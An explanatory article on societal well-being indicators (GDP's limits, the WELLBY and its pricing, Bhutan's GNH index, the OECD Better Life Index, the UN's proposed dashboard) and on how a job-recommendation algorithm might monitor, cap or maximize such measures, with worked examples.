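# Societal well-being indicators as targets for AI systems

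## What are well-being indicators, and how could an AI system use one?

A well-being indicator is a statistic of how well people's lives are going, such as average life satisfaction or life expectancy. Governments and international bodies publish dozens of them, largely because gross domestic product (GDP) measures only the money value of what an economy produces. Employment services, social media companies and ministries run software that ranks, recommends and allocates, and much of it optimizes a number that its builders chose. That number is rarely a well-being indicator. Whether a well-being indicator could be used instead depends on the kind of indicator, and even more on what the software would do with it.

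### What GDP leaves out

One standard way to compute GDP adds up consumption, private investment, public expenditure, exports minus imports, and changes in inventories. *GDP*, an essay by Policy Research in Macroeconomics (PRIME), defends the measure for its original purpose, because a government facing a recession has to know how much output the economy has lost before it can decide how much to spend.

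GDP misleads when people read it as a measure of how well off they are. The Stiglitz Commission, a panel of economists and social scientists that the French president convened in 2008, collected the standard examples. Traffic jams may raise GDP because cars burn more petrol, but they don't improve the lives of the people stuck in them. When a family starts paying for care that a relative used to provide for free, measured income rises even if the care is the same. Average income can rise while most people get poorer, if the gains at the top are large enough. GDP also leaves out leisure, so it doesn't reflect that someone who can afford the same goods on 1,500 hours of work a year is better off than someone who needs 2,000.

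The first official American figures on national income, a forerunner of GDP, came with a warning against misusing them. The Senate requested them from the Department of Commerce in 1932. Senator Robert La Follette, who sponsored the request, believed that federal spending could end the Depression, but, as BEA's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) recounts, nobody had the data to decide where the money should go. The economist Simon Kuznets was "in full charge of the work", according to the acknowledgments in the resulting report, the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). In its opening chapter, he pointed out that he had left out the unpaid work of family members. In passages that PRIME quotes, he also rejected the inference that a 30 percent fall in national income means a 30 percent fall in welfare, and he distrusted the false precision that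 a single number gives to what it measures.

By 1937 Kuznets wanted to go further and subtract from national income any spending that did people a "dis-service", including all spending on armaments. The economist Diane Coyle, quoted in Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, explains that he lost because the president would soon want a figure for the country's total capacity to produce, and one that showed arms spending as a loss of output would be no use to the president.

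Later economists tried to correct the total. William Nordhaus and James Tobin built a Measure of Economic Welfare, and Herman Daly and John Cobb built an Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare. Daly and Cobb's index accounted for income distribution and the depletion of natural resources (Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari, 2026).

Richard Easterlin's *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974) brought together surveys from nineteen countries in which people reported their own happiness. In all thirteen countries where people had rated their lives from 0 to 10, the highest status group gave higher ratings than the lowest, by almost 2 points on average. This pattern almost disappeared between countries, where ten of fourteen national averages lay within 1.1 points of each other although income per head varied tenfold. Easterlin had a decent series over time only for the United States, where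 the share of people calling themselves very happy rose from 39 percent in 1946 to 53 percent in 1957, then fell to 43 percent in 1970.

Easterlin's explanation was that people judge their income against the norm around them, which rises when everybody gets richer. Similarly, if Americans and Indians were asked whether they are very tall, fairly tall or not very tall, their answers would probably look much alike, because people compare themselves with their neighbours, even though Americans are taller on average. He was cautious about all this, especially the American series, and economists still argue about the Easterlin paradox. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers claimed in 2008 that it is an illusion and that growth does make people happier. The Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* reviews the dispute. Whoever is right, the 1974 paper used people's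 own answers alongside income statistics as evidence on whether a country was doing well.

Official statistics were slow to include well-being. The 2008 commission, with Joseph Stiglitz as president, Amartya Sen as adviser and Jean-Paul Fitoussi as coordinator, gave its report to Nicolas Sarkozy on 14 September 2009, according to INSEE's *Two years after the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi report*. The commission urged governments to shift the emphasis of their statistics from production to people's well-being, keep GDP for monitoring the economy, and add questions about life evaluation to official surveys. According to the OECD's *Beyond GDP*, the report set off many measurement projects around the world. The most recent is a set of indicators that a group of experts proposed to the United Nations in May 2026, also as a complement to GDP.

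### Kinds of indicator

Some indicators are objective, in the sense that an outsider could check them. These include life expectancy, years of schooling, the unemployment rate, and the amount of soot in the air. Others are subjective, consisting of people's own ratings. Easterlin used two kinds of ratings. One came from Gallup-type polls, which asked people how happy they were and offered three answers. The other came from the psychologist Hadley Cantril, who asked respondents to describe the best and worst lives they could imagine for themselves, then showed them a ladder with steps from 0 to 10 and asked where they stood.

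British official surveys measure life satisfaction by asking, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" Respondents pick a number from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). Their judgment of their life can differ from their mood that day. The parent of a newborn, for example, may be exhausted and worried but very satisfied with life. For that reason, the Stiglitz Commission wanted statisticians to measure life evaluations, pleasant feelings and unpleasant feelings separately.

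It also recommended both objective and subjective indicators, and the height analogy suggests why. If expectations adjust to circumstances, people in bad housing may rate their lives highly because they have stopped expecting anything better, and a government that looked only at their answers would leave the housing as it is. Objective figures show whether someone has a job and a flat, but not whether they think their life is good.

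Measures of well-being also differ in who weighs health against money, or safety against free time, and this determines whether the result is one number or several. Average life satisfaction is a single number, and survey respondents do the weighing themselves before they give a rating. The WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, builds on that rating. For a composite index, statisticians choose several indicators, weight them and combine them into one number, as with health, education and income in the UN's Human Development Index. A dashboard shows the indicators side by side and leaves the weighing to the reader.

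The choice of indicator can change which society appears to have made more progress. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), GDP per head grew by 17 percent in the European Union and 25 percent in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Over the same years, a composite index of ten aspects of well-being other than household income rose by 9.5 points in the EU and 1.2 in the US. This result favours the EU, whose own research centre published it, and a different list of ten aspects might well have narrowed the gap.

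The Stiglitz Commission leaned towards dashboards. It observed that a meter adding a car's speed to the petrol left in its tank would not help the driver. But it acknowledged strong demand for a single summary figure and asked statistical offices to supply the data for several such figures. The EU now uses some of both. Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues describe a measurement system with two layers of indicators and a set of summary indices.

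An algorithm that maximizes well-being needs a single quantity to maximize, so separate indicators have to be weighted and combined. Suppose a policy raises a health score by 2 points and lowers an education score by 1. With equal weights, the policy counts as an improvement, but if education has three times the weight of health, it counts as a harm. Someone has to choose the weights before the program can run, and data alone cannot determine them.

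### Objective functions and proxies

An algorithm's objective function is the quantity it is built or trained to maximize. Builders can only include what they can measure, so the function usually contains a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about.

A state employment service that recommends vacancies to unemployed people would like them to end up better off, but what it records is what they clicked on, where they applied and who hired them. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) report in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* that developers typically train job recommenders to predict these things. Bied and colleagues worked with France Travail, the French public employment service, and asked what the service should rank vacancies by if it cared about the welfare of job seekers.

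Their model gives every vacancy two features: how much the job would be worth to this person, and the probability $p$ that an application succeeds. People apply when the prospect is worth the effort and the risk of a rejection. An application therefore reveals that a job cleared the bar, and not by how much. The welfare value of showing someone a vacancy is the product of three things: the probability $p_a$ that the person applies, the probability $p$, and the average gain to the person if the application works out. Given a standard assumption about how tastes vary (a logistic distribution), the average gain depends on $p_a$ alone, and the score becomes, up to a constant,

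$$\Gamma = p \times \left(-\ln(1 - p_a)\right).$$

A service can compute this from two predictions that it is able to make. Three invented vacancies show how the proxies go wrong.

| Vacancy | Chance that the person applies | Chance that an application succeeds | Chance of a hire | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | 1.6% | 0.032 |
| B | 10% | 40% | 4.0% | 0.042 |
| C | 60% | 6% | 3.6% | 0.055 |

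A system that maximizes applications ranks job A first because it is popular, though almost no applicant gets it. One that maximizes hires picks job B, which is easy to get, though this person hardly wants it. The welfare score favours job C.

Bied and colleagues ran two randomized experiments on the French service's users. In the earlier one, job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined their stated preferences with their hiring prospects than to recommendations based on either alone. The later one added a ranking by predicted applications and an approximation of the welfare score, and both clearly beat the original systems. The approximation came close to the best that the model allows, but the ranking by applications was only a little behind, so a proxy can be wrong in theory and still achieve most of the benefit. Ranking by hires also comes near the welfare ranking when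 people apply to only a small share of the jobs they see, which is a more realistic case than the one in the table. However, the measure used in all of these comparisons comes from the same model that produced the score.

The welfare score is still a proxy. It leaves out employers and everyone else besides the job seeker. It ranks vacancies for each person separately, so it can send many people to the same opening and reduce each person's chances, a problem that the researchers acknowledge but set aside. It also infers a job's value from the decision to apply, which applicants make before they have worked in the job.

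### Monitoring, limiting, maximizing

Suppose the employment service also asked its users the life satisfaction question six months after they registered. It could use the answers in three different ways.

Staff could use the indicator to monitor the system. The software ranks vacancies as before, without using the answers. Staff compare the scores of users randomly assigned to different versions of the recommendations, and if one group does worse, they investigate and decide what to change. Random assignment matters because life satisfaction changes for many reasons unrelated to the website. Benczur, Boskovic and colleagues (2025) describe the same role for the EU's dashboard in *Measuring sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, calling it a "central monitoring tool" for checking that economic growth serves well-being. Monitoring can work with slow data and any number of indicators, and a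 faulty figure leads to a false alarm or a missed problem. Its weakness is that it changes nothing unless someone acts on the results.

The indicator could set a limit. The service still maximizes its welfare score $\Gamma$, but only subject to $W \geq w_{\min}$, where $W$ is average life satisfaction among users and $w_{\min}$ is a floor. The rule might be that no new ranking goes live if users in a trial report lower satisfaction than the comparison group by more than an agreed margin, with a separate test for the long-term unemployed. The Stiglitz Commission described something similar for natural resources and other stocks, where the aim is to keep each one above "some critical threshold". Several floors can apply at once, so the service can use a dashboard of indicators without weighting them. Someone still has to choose the floors, and if they are too strict, no version of the software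 will pass. Above the floor the indicator has no influence, so a ranking that leaves average satisfaction at 7 is as acceptable as one that raises it to 7.5.

Alternatively, the software could maximize life satisfaction. Because it has to rank vacancies today and the survey answers arrive in six months, it would have to maximize a prediction of what each person would later answer for each vacancy. Pay, commuting time and the job seeker's own stated wishes would count only so far as they change that prediction. A woman who asked for work as an electrician could find warehouse jobs at the top of her list because people with her profile tend to report higher scores there. Among thousands of vacancies, the one with the highest predicted score is also quite likely to be one that the model overrates. This is one route to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once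 it becomes a target. If the service also allocated scarce resources, such as training places or hours with a counsellor, maximizing the average would direct them to the people whose answers are easiest to raise, who may not be the people who are worst off.

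## How does the WELLBY put well-being into one number?

The WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, lets analysts add up changes in life satisfaction across people and years. Paul Frijters, an economist at the London School of Economics, and his colleagues first used the term in print in 2020. The British Treasury adopted the measure in 2021, and New Zealand's Treasury did so in 2022.

A WELLBY is one point for one person for one year. Someone who moves from 5 to 6 for a year and then falls back has gained one WELLBY, and ten people who each gain a tenth of a point for a year have gained one WELLBY in total.

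### Counting WELLBYs

Let $\Delta s_{it}$ be the difference that a policy makes to the life satisfaction of person $i$ in year $t$, compared with what the person would have answered without the policy. With $N$ people affected over $T$ years, the policy produces

$$W = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{1}{(1+r)^t} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta s_{it}$$

The discount rate $r$ makes later WELLBYs count for less, on the grounds that people generally prefer to have benefits sooner. For British appraisals, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting tells analysts to multiply each year's costs and benefits by a standard discount factor.

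If a programme raises the life satisfaction of 2,000 people by 0.3 points for two years, it produces 2,000 × 0.3 × 2 = 1,200 WELLBYs before discounting. At the Treasury's value of £13,000 each, they are worth £15.6 million. An illustrative discount rate of 3 percent would reduce the second year's 600 WELLBYs to about 583 and the total value to £15.4 million.

The term $\Delta s_{it}$ is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how the same person would have answered without the programme. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) therefore puts most confidence in randomized trials and in natural experiments, where chance or a rule change affects some people and not others. It acknowledges that few such studies of well-being exist.

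### Where the £13,000 comes from

The Treasury wanted a price in pounds so that analysts could compare a gain in life satisfaction with journey times or building costs in the same cost-benefit analysis. The UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), which civil servants wrote to support the guidance, derives the price in two ways and takes the midpoint.

The lower figure is based on the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which health economists use to compare treatments. The government already valued a QALY at £60,000 in 2014 prices, or £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average, and the paper assumes that a life rated 1 is about as good as being dead. A year in good health is then worth 8 − 1 = 7 points, so one point is worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023.

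The upper figure comes from what people would give up in income. Suppose that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income $M$:

$$s = a + \beta \ln M.$$

An extra pound then adds $\beta / M$ points, so a small gain in satisfaction is worth $M / \beta$ pounds per point. The economist Daniel Fujiwara estimated $\beta$ at 1.96 from an experiment in which 282 people each made ten choices between two options. With average earnings of £30,673, this gives roughly £15,600 per point, which the paper rounds to £16,000. The recommended range is therefore £10,000 to £16,000, with a midpoint of £13,000.

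The result depends heavily on $\beta$. A study of Swedish lottery winners put it between 0.35 and 0.50 in the long run. At 0.35, one point for one year would be worth around £80,000, which is more than the government pays for a year of healthy life. The paper sets the lottery evidence aside because the wins were over $100,000, far larger than the changes most policies bring about, and because a prize involves no trade-off, whereas cost-benefit analysis tries to capture what people would willingly give up. But it also lists consistency with the government's existing values among its criteria, so the WELLBY and the QALY agree partly by design. It also acknowledges that the effect people experience may be a better guide than their choices, because people predict their own satisfaction badly. One independent check supports the low end of the WELLBY's value. In a study by Huang and colleagues,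 a one-off loss of about £9,000 lowered life satisfaction by one point for a year, which comes to £10,246 in 2019 prices.

All these figures are in 2019 prices, and evaluators differ on whether to update them. *Using WELLBYs to demonstrate the social value of social prescribing* (Dayson, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses an updated value of £14,076, with a range from £10,827 to £17,324. Another study of social prescribing, described in the National Academy for Social Prescribing's *Social prescribing delivers £9 wellbeing benefit for each £1 invested*, kept the £13,000 figure.

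### Ranking by cost per WELLBY

Analysts can also leave out the price and compare what different programmes spend to produce one WELLBY. HM Treasury illustrates this with two invented programmes for patients in deprived areas. The first costs £2,000 per person and raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points over the year, so each WELLBY costs £3,158. The second, a course of group support, costs £550 and raises it by 0.55 points, so each WELLBY costs £1,000. The first does slightly more for each patient, but £100,000 buys about 32 WELLBYs from the first programme and 100 from the second.

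The Happier Lives Institute, which uses WELLBYs to recommend charities, has ranked 27 programmes. According to its *What is a WELLBY?*, Friendship Bench, which offers psychotherapy in low-income countries, produces 48.5 WELLBYs per $1,000, while the least cost-effective charity, a British mentoring and exercise programme, produces 0.12. Psychotherapy came out about five times as cost-effective as giving people cash, and a ranking by health or income alone would have missed much of that difference. Small differences in rank mean little, though, because the analyses range from shallow to in-depth.

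To decide whether a programme is worth funding, an analyst has to compare its cost per WELLBY with what a WELLBY is worth, the £13,000 given earlier. The method also assumes that life satisfaction captures every outcome that matters, so it would undervalue a flood barrier that protects property, for example.

### How a WELLBY differs from a QALY

Both units multiply the quality of life by its length. For a QALY, quality means health. In the version used in British appraisals, a year counts as 1 if the person has no problems with mobility, self-care or usual activities, no pain and no anxiety or depression. Death counts as 0, and states worse than death can be negative. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, generally considers a treatment cost-effective if it costs less than £20,000 per QALY, and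 sometimes accepts up to £30,000.

A WELLBY is broader than a QALY because people judge their life as a whole. Loneliness or losing a job can lower life satisfaction without changing any of the health scores used to calculate QALYs. Because health also affects life satisfaction, analysts who add a programme's QALYs to its WELLBYs may count the same benefit twice, and HM Treasury warns them against it.

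There is no fixed exchange rate between QALYs and WELLBYs. The Treasury's lower bound implies that a QALY equals seven WELLBYs, the difference in life satisfaction points between death and good health. A comparison published by the National Academy for Social Prescribing uses 2.5 instead, which converts a Welsh exercise scheme's £12,111 per QALY into £4,844 per WELLBY. At the Treasury's rate, the same scheme would cost £1,730 per WELLBY. These different rates can both seem reasonable partly because, in surveys, people who call their health very bad still rate their lives at around 5 on average, only three points below people in good health.

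Cookson, Cotton-Barrett and colleagues, in *Years of Good Life Based on Consumption and Health*, propose broadening the QALY without asking anyone about life satisfaction. They calculate the quality of each year from a person's health and material living standard. A year in full health at a good standard of living scores 1, and a year not worth living scores 0. They argue that these data are easier to obtain and more informative than satisfaction scores. Their measure would reflect a pay cut or an illness, but it would not reflect loneliness unless analysts added a separate adjustment.

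### Equal steps and equal people

Adding up WELLBYs only makes sense if every step on the scale is the same size, so that going from 3 to 4 is as good as going from 7 to 8, and if a point means the same for everybody. Frijters and Christian Krekel cite research suggesting that respondents treat the steps as equal, though the evidence is contested.

The unit also gives every person equal weight. Raising one person by 0.7 points counts the same as raising seven people by 0.1 each, and a point gained by someone at 3 counts the same as a point gained by someone at 8. Critics who want priority for the worst off object to this, but using a single price per WELLBY does avoid a bias against poor people in conventional cost-benefit analysis, which values benefits at what people would pay for them. Cookson and colleagues imagine a dying billionaire who would pay a billion dollars for three more months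 of chemotherapy, and a pauper with a disabling skin disease who can't pay one dollar for fifty healthy years. The billionaire's treatment is worth far more when valued by willingness to pay, but the pauper's is worth far more when every WELLBY has the same price.

For changes larger than half a point, the Treasury asks for a second calculation, because people would pay less per point for a large gain than for a small one as they have less money left.

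### The zero point

An analyst comparing two ways of improving lives needs only differences in satisfaction. To compare improving lives with saving them, the analyst also needs a zero point $z$, the score at which living is no better than being dead. Each extra year of life at satisfaction $s$ is then worth $s - z$ WELLBYs.

Two hypothetical programmes have the same budget. One prevents the deaths of 100 people, who each live ten more years at a satisfaction of 6. The other raises the satisfaction of 900 people by half a point, also for ten years.

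| Zero point | WELLBYs from saving 100 lives | WELLBYs from improving 900 lives | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 4,500 | Saving lives |
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,500 | Saving lives |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,500 | Improving lives |

The ranking reverses at a zero point of 1.5, and plausible values lie on both sides. Frijters and Krekel put the zero point at 2, and a small British study found about the same by asking people at what score they would be indifferent between living and not living. The UK government's paper uses 1, on the grounds that 2 must be too high because far more people give scores of 2 or lower than die by suicide. This is weak evidence, since people with very low scores may expect things to improve or may go on living for the sake of others. The paper describes the zero point as uncertain and recommends more research.

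Moving the zero point would also change the price of a WELLBY. With $z = 2$, good health would be worth six points instead of seven, and the Treasury's lower bound would rise from £10,023 to £11,693. A year of healthy life would still be worth £70,158, but every improvement in satisfaction would be worth 17 percent more. The recommended £13,000 is already inconsistent with that QALY value, because seven points at that price make a healthy year worth £91,000.

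If the zero point $z$ is 2, each further year lived by someone who answers 1 counts as a loss of one WELLBY. A system that maximized total WELLBYs would count that person's early death as a gain unless a separate rule prevented this. A less drastic consequence is that saving someone in very bad health, at a score of 5, counts for less than saving someone at 8.

### What users found, and what defenders answer

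Dayson and colleagues applied the WELLBY to green social prescribing, in which health workers in England refer people to activities such as gardening groups or nature walks. The programme aimed to improve mental health and ran in seven areas. Among 536 participants who answered the life satisfaction question before and after, the estimated average gain was 1.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.6. Most of the second answers came six to twelve weeks after referral, and the researchers counted the gain only for that period. They valued the gain over nine weeks at £4,968 per person.

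They then cut this figure because the Treasury warns that its price can overstate the value of large changes. They kept the price but replaced the 1.7-point gain with 0.7, the bottom of the confidence interval, which reduced the value to £1,675. This cut was larger than necessary. The logarithmic curve behind the Treasury's upper bound would take about a third off the value of a 1.7-point gain that lasted a year, whereas the substitution took off almost 60 percent. But if a 0.7-point gain did last a full year, it would be worth about £9,850. The value per person therefore depends mostly on how long the effect lasts, which the study didn't measure.

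The average benefit of £1,675 per person, at an average cost of £703, gives a return of £2.38 for each pound spent. Cheap activities returned £5.90, while the most expensive, which served people with more severe mental illness, returned only £0.99. Dayson and colleagues conclude that the WELLBY works less well for severe illness and that clinical measures may suit those programmes better. But they lacked consistent data on outcomes by level of need, so they divided the same average benefit by different costs. The low return therefore reflects the higher cost of those activities and doesn't show that severely ill people gained less.

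They also had no control group. Participants started at 4.7, far below the national average of 7.5, and some people at a low point recover without help. Under the Treasury's guidance, only effects backed by convincing causal evidence should be given a monetary value.

Defenders of the unit point first to its simplicity. As Dayson and colleagues summarize the case made by Frijters and others, the WELLBY is based on one question already included in national surveys, and anyone can check the sums. It also suits large programmes with many parts, where a separate measure for each effect would be unmanageable. A simple unit doesn't make up for a missing control group, and Frijters, Krekel and Richard Layard, also an economist at the London School of Economics, address that problem differently. According to the UK government's paper, advocates of the approach want governments to evaluate the well-being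 effects of policies on a massive scale, so that reliable estimates of $\Delta s_{it}$ exist for most kinds of spending. They also accept that there may be a case for giving extra weight to the people with the lowest scores.

Layard and his allies would go further than the Treasury and allocate the whole government budget by funding the programmes with the lowest cost per WELLBY first, until the money runs out. The cost per WELLBY of the last programme funded would be the most the government pays for a WELLBY, similar to the threshold NICE uses for the QALY. The dispute over lottery winners would matter much less, because analysts would no longer convert satisfaction into pounds and would count a change in income only by its effect on satisfaction.

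The discussion paper rejected this for the Treasury's purposes, because many policies lack well-being evidence and because it would require a fundamental change in how government allocates money. Five years later, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's manual for appraising spending, still tells officials not to decide on a ranking by net benefit alone, but also to weigh risk, benefits that have no price, and who gains and loses.

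## How are Bhutan's, the OECD's and the UN's measures built?

The WELLBY relies on survey respondents to weigh their health against their income before they pick a number. Other measures start from many separate facts about people's lives, so someone has to decide how much each fact counts. Bhutan's index has fixed weights, while the OECD lets visitors to its website set their own. The experts who proposed a set of indicators to the United Nations in 2026 did not settle how to weight them.

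### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index

Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, proposed Gross National Happiness in the 1970s as the goal of his country's development. The index came much later and draws on national surveys from 2010, 2015 and 2022. For the 2022 survey, interviewers questioned 11,052 people aged 15 and over.

*GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023) sorts the answers into 33 indicators under nine domains: living standards, health, education, psychological well-being, time use, culture, community life, quality of government, and the environment. The domains are weighted equally. Each indicator has a threshold, which a person either reaches or misses. Here are seven of the thresholds.

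| Indicator | What a person needs | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | At least eight hours | 5.6% |
| Life satisfaction | 19 or more on a scale from 5 to 25 | 3.7% |
| Spirituality | A minimum score for prayer, meditation and attention to karma | 3.7% |
| Household income | About 33,000 ngultrum a year per member | 3.7% |
| Schooling | Six years | 3.3% |
| Artisan skills | Some skill in at least one of 13 traditional crafts | 3.3% |
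| Self-rated health | "Excellent" or "very good" | 1.1% |

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index measures life satisfaction by adding up five ratings, for health, occupation, family, standard of living and work-life balance, whereas British surveys use a single question with a 0 to 10 scale.

A person's sufficiency score is the total weight of the indicators on which they reach the threshold. Someone who sleeps eight hours but works ten gets half the weight of the time-use domain, or 5.6 points out of 100. Anyone who scores at least 66 points counts as happy. Bhutan chose that cutoff as a value judgment, after consulting officials, local representatives and groups outside government. It lets people count as happy even if they lack some of the conditions, by choice or because their circumstances differ.

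"Happy" therefore means having enough of the listed conditions, whatever the person feels. Someone who misses all four psychological thresholds, including life satisfaction, loses only 11 points and can still count as happy. The weights are also a matter of choice. Prayer and karma count as much as income, and knowing how to weave counts as much as six years of school. This may suit a country where 85 percent of respondents are Buddhist and the government wants to keep traditional crafts alive. But a Bhutanese person with no religion starts 3.7 points behind, and few other countries could adopt the list unchanged.

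To get the national figure, let $H$ be the share of people who count as happy and $A$ the average score of everyone else. Then

$$\text{GNH} = H + (1 - H) \times A = 1 - (1 - H)(1 - A).$$

The second form is easier to interpret. It multiplies the share of people who are not yet happy by their average shortfall from a full score, then subtracts the result from one. Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed the method in poverty research to measure how many people lack several necessities at once and how many necessities each of them lacks.

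*GNH Indicators for GNH Index & GNH of Business Assessment*, a set of slides by the Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies, the national research centre that runs the survey, contains the figures needed to calculate the index. In 2022, 51.92 percent of people were not yet happy. Their average score was 57.89 percent, so their average shortfall was 42.11 percent, and the index was 1 − 0.5192 × 0.4211 = 0.781. The same calculation reproduces the published results of the earlier surveys.

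| Survey | Share who count as happy | Average score of everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 40.9% | 56.6% | 0.743 |
| 2015 | 43.4% | 57.0% | 0.756 |
| 2022 | 48.1% | 57.9% | 0.781 |

Most of the rise came from people crossing the cutoff. The index would still have reached 0.775 if the average score of people below the cutoff had stayed at its 2010 level. Crossing has a large effect because a person below 66 percent contributes their own score to the national average, while a person above it contributes a full 1. Suppose two people start getting enough sleep, which adds 5.6 points to each of their scores. One goes from 40 to 45.6 percent and contributes 0.056 more. The other goes from 62 to 67.6 percent, so their contribution rises from 0.62 to 1, a gain nearly seven times as large. Better sleep would not change the contribution of someone already at 70 percent.

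The index can also rank places differently from the share of happy people. Tsirang district has a larger share of happy people than Chukha (51.9 percent against 50.8), but Chukha has the higher index (0.802 against 0.797) because its people who are not yet happy lack less. The gap is small, and Ura and colleagues caution that some differences between districts are not statistically significant.

Because the surveyors keep each person's answers together, officials can break the index down by place and indicator. They have also used it to set targets in national plans. In 2022, 66.8 percent of people in the highest-scoring district, Bumthang, counted as happy, compared with 34.1 percent in the lowest, Tashi Yangtse. Nationally, 96.2 percent reached the threshold for safety, but only 14.3 percent reached the one for knowledge, which covers local legends, festivals and traditional songs as well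 as the constitution and how HIV spreads. A national average for each subject would not show which of these shortfalls affect the same people.

### The OECD's Better Life Index

The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, launched the Better Life Index in 2011 together with a broader well-being framework. In a foreword to the Bhutanese report, OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann says the framework covers current well-being, inequalities in it, and the natural, economic, human and social resources for future well-being. The Better Life Index is an online tool that covers only current well-being and gives each country one score.

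The original version had eleven topics, which Opendatasoft, a company that hosts public data, lists as housing, income, jobs, community, education, environment, governance, health, life satisfaction, safety and work-life balance. The OECD revised the index in 2025 to match changes in the framework, and it now has 24 headline indicators. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so they do not show whether a country has improved since 2011.

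According to the OECD's *Well-being Data Monitor*, the calculation starts by putting every indicator on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{\text{value} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

If life expectancy ran from 74 to 84 years, a country at 82 would score 0.8. For something harmful, such as homicide, the OECD subtracts the result from 1. It then averages the indicators within each topic. The score for Work and Job Quality, for instance, is the simple average of the employment rate, the gender wage gap and long paid working hours. About 8 percent of the data are estimates, used where a country has no figure.

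The user then rates each topic from 0 (not important) to 10 (very important), starting from a default of 5. A topic's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all the ratings. If a user gives Knowledge and Skills a 10 and leaves the other ten topics at 5, that topic's weight is 10/60, or 16.7 percent, and each of the others has a weight of 8.3 percent.

That change alone can reverse a ranking. For example, two hypothetical countries could each score 0.6 on nine of the topics and differ on the other two.

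| Country | Work and Job Quality | Knowledge and Skills | Score with every topic at 5 | Score with Knowledge and Skills at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.609 | 0.592 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.600 | 0.608 |

X is ahead on the default settings, but Y is ahead for a user who cares most about education, even though neither country has changed.

Letting users set the weights involves the public in the debate about what a good society is. It also means that the OECD, which is run by governments, doesn't have to rank those governments by its own priorities. *What matters the most to people*, an OECD paper, studies the weights that nearly 130,000 users have chosen since 2011, and tests whether people's satisfaction with one part of their lives affects the weight they give it. The average of those weights is still a poor substitute for a vote, because the users chose to visit a website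 about well-being statistics.

Users also have less control than the ratings suggest, because converting indicators to a 0 to 1 scale sets trade-offs between them. Suppose life expectancy, ranging from 74 to 84 years, were the only indicator in one topic, and the share of people who feel safe at night, ranging from 40 to 90 percent, were the only indicator in another. With equal weights, ten years of life expectancy would count as much as 50 percentage points of perceived safety, so one year would be worth 5 points. If a country with a life expectancy of 64 then joined and the OECD extended the scale to include it, one year would be worth only 2.5 points, although no user had changed a rating.

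Another limitation is that the index uses national averages. In a country of two people, the averages are the same whether one person is healthy and employed and the other is neither, or one is only healthy and the other only employed. Bhutan's method would distinguish these cases because it counts conditions person by person. *Towards a distribution-sensitive Better Life Index* proposes ways for the OECD to do something similar, but acknowledges that the detailed data on individuals don't exist for all the countries.

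### The UN's 31 indicators

In the 2024 Pact for the Future, the UN's member states asked for a limited number of indicators that every country could use alongside GDP. The secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed a group of experts in May 2025, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig as co-chairs. The group's report, the United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), proposes a four-part dashboard.

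| Part | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Healthy life expectancy, household income, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 percent, poverty, women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, young people without work or training, environmental assets |

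Many countries already collect the data for close to half of the indicators, because these come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set themselves for 2030. Mexico, for example, has mapped 21 of the 31. But the figures for several indicators arrive two to four years late on average, whereas governments publish GDP every quarter. The experts warn that no statistic can meaningfully capture violations such as torture and forced disappearances, and they want qualitative monitoring and strong institutions to cover those.

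A dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when loneliness falls and air pollution rises, and the experts recognized that much of GDP's appeal comes from being one figure that is easy to compare. They therefore recommended developing a few headline figures to publish alongside GDP. They could not agree on which ones, and offered two illustrations instead.

The simpler illustration adjusts household income per head for inequality, relative to a fixed reference level. One way is to use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. If the reference Gini is 0.36, a country with an average income of $20,000 and a Gini of 0.45 would get an adjusted figure of 20,000 × (1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.36), or about $17,200. With the same income and a Gini of 0.30, it would get about $21,900. Even this adjustment requires a judgment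 about how much inequality matters, and using a different measure of inequality could change the order of countries. The other illustration also lowers a country's figure when its results for health, the environment or other aspects of life fall below a benchmark such as the median. Economists have estimates of how much income people would trade for a longer life, but they lack similar estimates for several other aspects.

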